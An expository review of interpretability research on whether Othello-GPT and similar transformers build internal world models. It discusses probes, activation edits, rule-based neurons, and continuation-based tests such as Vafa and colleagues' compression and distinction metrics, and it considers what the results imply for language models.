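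In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons whose activity follows rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

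Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each tile, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, one diagonal and the other along a row or column, and switched off the neurons matching one of them. Outside the central 16 tiles, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34.4% of positions where the targeted pattern made it legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where the other pattern did. The neurons therefore matter for the patterns they match. But in most positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept at least 10% of its probability, so they conclude that the model has other mechanisms that the trees don't capture.

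### Do many local rules count against a world model?

A single procedure for flipping discs would look much more like an understanding of Othello than a collection of rules like the one for A4 does, but Othello-GPT would struggle to use one. A person can update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence, while the model has only eight layers. The model also can't build on finished boards from earlier moves, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of Lin and colleagues' post. If it completes each board at the fifth layer, the sixth is the first that can read the earlier boards, and by then the current board is already complete. The model therefore has to work out the flips largely in parallel, from partial information.

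Another reader argued that an algorithm running in parallel may look like many local checks. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and the loop that organises them is visible only in the source code. On this view, the test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. The A4 rule is some evidence against such a description, because it does not carry over to other lines, but one neuron can't settle the question for the whole model.

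A world model, as defined here, is a representation that the model uses and from which one can reconstruct the board. Approximate rules can produce such a representation, so a compact algorithm is not required. But they make it less trustworthy, since it may be wrong in unusual positions where the rules fail to correct each other. The rules also appear to contribute to a single representation of the board. When Singh and colleagues removed each tile's probe directions from the activations and trained new linear probes on what remained, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so they found no second linear copy.

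In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested how closely a network's internal board is tied to one set of rules. They trained networks of the same design on pairs of games that share a board but have different rules. One variant flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Another lets players place a disc next to any of their own and removes trapped discs from the board.

Within each network, the researchers trained a separate probe on each of the two games, then used the probe from one game to edit positions in the other. These edits worked almost as well as edits with the game's own probe, even for the variant that removes discs. If the network had learned two unrelated sets of shortcuts for predicting moves from earlier moves, the same directions would probably not work in both games.

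The network must still apply the right rules, but many openings are legal in both standard Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice of rules to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that tracks where the two games would produce different boards. Among moves legal in only one of the games, they measured the share of probability that the network gave to standard Othello moves. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share from 48% to 68%, and pushing it towards the variant lowered the share to 1%. The network thus uses mostly the same board representation for both games, and a separate, much smaller mechanism selects the rules.

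## What Othello-GPT shows about language models

Kenneth Li presented the Othello result to a wider audience in an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, using a story about a crow. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Two friends play Othello near a window and call out each move. A crow outside hears them but cannot see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. One player looks at its perch and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The player rearranges some seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the position the seeds now show.

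The seeds stand for the network's activations, and the player's inspection and rearrangement of them stand for probing and editing. If the story represents the experiment fairly, a network can learn the hidden state of a game from a record of moves alone. The experiment does not show whether ordinary text is enough to learn about the world it describes.

### What readers inferred

A January 2023 post about Othello-GPT on the forum LessWrong was titled *Large language models learn to represent the world*, although the model is not large and was not trained on language. The post was more careful than its title. Its author concluded that the network had built something that amounts to a model of the board and was using it to choose moves, but was unsure whether to call this a "world model" and gave an objection they could not refute.

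The objection is that a list of legal moves already reveals much of the board, so a probe could partly reconstruct the position from any network that can work out the legal moves. Editing the "board" might then just be an indirect way of editing that list.

But a list of legal moves doesn't determine the board. If black opens with D6 instead of C5, D5 flips as before and white's legal replies are again C4, C6 and E6, even though the board is different. Late in the game, the list leaves much more of the board undetermined. Ten empty tiles allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different lists of legal moves, far too few to determine the colours of the other 54 discs. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes misread only 0.4% of tiles on average in the best layer, so the activations must contain more information than the list.

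In a later review of the post, the author called the Othello paper good evidence that even small transformers can build internal models that "aren't just symbol-pushing". This claim about what transformers can do is narrower than the post's title.

Philosophers have also discussed the result. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, set out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents something: it must carry information about that thing, affect behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. There is a good case that Othello-GPT meets all three. Probes can read the board from its activations, and editing the board encoded there changes the predicted moves. After an edit, the encoded board no longer matches the real one, and the network's predictions fit the incorrect board.

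Millière and Buckner concluded only that the Othello studies give "tentative evidence" that transformers can acquire world models, "at least in toy domains". They added that Othello-GPT is not strictly a language model.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, tracking the state of the world, and grasping general principles. They count Othello-GPT as a clear case of the second, and a dynamic one, because the network updates its representation of the board as the game proceeds, whereas a stored fact such as Marie Curie's profession stays fixed after training. Their examples of grasping general principles come from other networks, including one that learned a compact method for modular addition.

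They defend this reading against a sceptic who compares the board to a jet stream in a climate model. A classifier could find jet streams in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz give three replies:

- a linear probe can read the board, so the network has organised it in a simple form;
- the probe directions for neighbouring tiles lie near each other, so the representation mirrors the board's layout;
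- editing the board changes the moves.

The third reply matters most, because a simple format doesn't show that a network uses what it stores. The one-layer network, for example, had a readable board that it didn't use. Beckmann and Queloz note that they did not test whether the network relies on the spatial layout, and that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of that layout even in probes trained on random projections of the moves.

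They also describe the network as a language model, so on their account the result is already about language models, but the interesting question is what happens when the training data is text. They are cautious about that too, comparing Othello-GPT to a fruit fly experiment and warning against extending the result to a world that is open-ended, noisy and non-deterministic.

### From one board to ordinary text

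Millière and Buckner name two conditions that a language model would presumably have to meet to develop a model of the world. Its training text must contain enough information to build one, and the pressure to predict the next word must be strong enough to make the network do so. They thought neither was guaranteed, because networks tend to rely on shortcuts until those stop improving their predictions.

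Othello meets both conditions almost perfectly. The list of moves determines the whole board. The synthetic model was trained on about 1.2 billion error-free moves, all played on the same 64 tiles under the same rules. Because the moves were chosen at random, the only thing to learn was which moves were legal.

Text differs in all of these respects. Writers leave out most of what they know, and they make mistakes, tell lies and write fiction. A network can also improve its predictions of text for a long time by learning spelling, grammar and style, none of which requires it to track the situation a text describes. But some text is hard to predict without doing so. Millière and Buckner suggest that everyday reasoning about physical objects may be such a case, where learning a world model would eventually improve predictions enough to be worthwhile.

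The championship model, trained on only about 7 million moves from human games, lies somewhere between these cases.

### Testing more than the next move

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking single moves is a poor test of whether a network has learned a game. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

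They compare longer continuations instead, and the Othello openings above show why. After either C5 or D6, white can reply C6. Black can then play C7 if the game began with C5, but not if it began with D6. The continuation C6, C7 therefore distinguishes two boards that the next move alone cannot. Conversely, the move lists C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same board, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both.

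Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. They applied three measures to Li and colleagues' own networks:

- **Compression precision** uses two move lists that reach the same board. The network generates 30 continuations after one list, and the pair passes only if it accepts all of them after the other.
- **Distinction precision** uses two lists that reach different boards. It is the share of the differences the network draws between them that are real.
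- **Distinction recall** is the share of the real differences that the network draws.

| | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

They also had each network play whole games while they sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal move, either a random one or the one the network rated least likely. The table gives the share of games in which every move was legal.

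| Moves replaced | Championship, random | Championship, least likely | Synthetic, random | Synthetic, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the synthetic model recovered the true game and the championship model did not. This is strong evidence for a world representation in the synthetic model, obtained without examining the network's internals. It also further weakens the LessWrong objection, because a network that represented only the legal next moves could not distinguish boards that share those moves but allow different ones later.

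The championship model's scores in the first table are harder to interpret because it learned to predict what people play, and people avoid many legal moves. A perfect predictor of human play would give some legal moves a probability below 1%, which would lower its score on the distinction test.

The detour test does not have this problem, because it depends only on whether the network's own moves are legal. When 1% of moves are replaced, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replacement, and the championship model failed in roughly a third of all games. One unusual move was therefore often enough to make the model play an illegal one later, so it had evidently not learned to follow the rules far beyond familiar play.

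Vafa and colleagues tried a similar test on eight language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further clue consistent with only one set, and its compression precision was 0.21. The best model scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these scores how models from 2026 would do.

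### An accurate map behind wrong turns

In the same study's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi trips through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. But even the best network, trained on random routes, had a compression precision of only 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from its routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

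Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disputed this in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map inside the network trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to its destination. In a test of 200 such edits, the network chose the right turn from the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the activation directions of random intersections.

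They then examined the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection. The network's errors on the failed pairs arose later, during the continuations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to how the network stores its map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so the directions representing them overlap. The signal for the true position is normally strong enough to stand out, but it weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes and 5.4% in one of the tests. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest and lead to an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal throughout the ride raised the compression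 score from 0.52 to 0.69, so weak signals explain part of the failure but probably not all.

The reply has limits. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict looks right for that network. The reply also concerns taxi routes, not Othello. Li and colleagues' probes misread about a tenth of the tiles in the championship model, so an inaccurate board could explain some of the championship model's failures. Still, the taxi study establishes that bad behaviour alone cannot show that a network lacks an accurate map.

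### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network uses the board state when it learns a new task. They trained new Othello networks of five designs, then fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on artificial tasks. Each task gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and supplied 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared each network's predictions for move lists it had not seen in that task.

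A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different move lists that reach the same board. It should also treat different boards independently. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one:

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello first | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |

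Othello training did not improve the first score and lowered the second. The researchers then split the second score by legal moves, and it was 0.625 for boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for boards with the same ones. All five designs scored lower on boards with the same legal moves, so the networks tended to treat such boards as alike, for example those after C5 and D6.

This revives only part of the LessWrong objection, because Othello training did help the same networks on tasks that depend on the actual discs. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict whether black or white had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6% with prior Othello training and 75.4% without. Information about legal moves alone would not help much with that prediction. The random-label test also used only short openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves.

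Results from the taxi network suggest how both findings could be true. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions in the network's activations, although they remained distinguishable. This similarity even helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. If Othello networks arrange boards similarly, a few fine-tuning steps might pick up the grouping by legal moves more easily than the details of each board. Neither study tests this directly.

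Vafa and colleagues found a clearer failure in physics. A network trained on simulated solar systems predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. They fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, but got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Evidently, a network can predict a process very well without learning the law behind it in a reusable form.

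### Evidence closer to language

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, each model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 2.8–6.2%.

They also found that pretraining on text often made Othello harder to learn. After training on 2,000 synthetic games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 74.4% of the time if it had been pretrained on text and 49.2% if it had not. The study shows that Li and colleagues' result on legal moves does not depend on one small network, but the models still learned the game from Othello moves, not from language.

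Li and colleagues' edits are better evidence for an internal board than Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of models, because the edits test what the network does with its board. Yuan and Søgaard fitted a map from one model's activations to another's and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on synthetic games they still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two models given the same moves could also develop similar activations without either representing the board accurately.

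Millière and Buckner note that Karvonen (2024) found results like those for Othello-GPT in a transformer trained on chess moves. They also describe another part of the beaker study that Andreas recounts, in which Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) edited a language model's activations. The researchers took two passages, each describing someone emptying a different beaker, and combined activations from both. The model's input then implied that both beakers were empty, although neither passage said so. The instructions the model wrote from this input were more often consistent with two empty beakers than those it wrote from either passage alone. The instructions were not always consistent, and the models had received extra training on these simple scenarios, but as in the Othello experiments, the researchers changed the activations and tested whether the output fit the changed state.

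Evidence from larger models came later. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that Llama-2 holds information about where places are and when events happened. In 2024, Millière and Buckner still found little evidence from interventions on the most capable models, partly because companies had not released the models' weights. That year, Templeton and colleagues provided such evidence from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Templeton's team found a direction that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the team raised its activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model answered that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

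Such a direction represents a concept, and the model clearly uses it. But it does not track a changing situation, and the Othello board was interesting because the model did track it. Research on such tracking has continued, and Beckmann and colleagues cite several recent studies of how language models handle spatial descriptions. They also cite Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can form a representation from the text of a prompt and sometimes still fail to use it. As with Othello-GPT, researchers who find a representation in a language model must therefore also test whether the model uses it.

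Kenneth Li meanwhile applied the editing method to language models. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues changed a model's activations while it answered questions, to make its answers more truthful.
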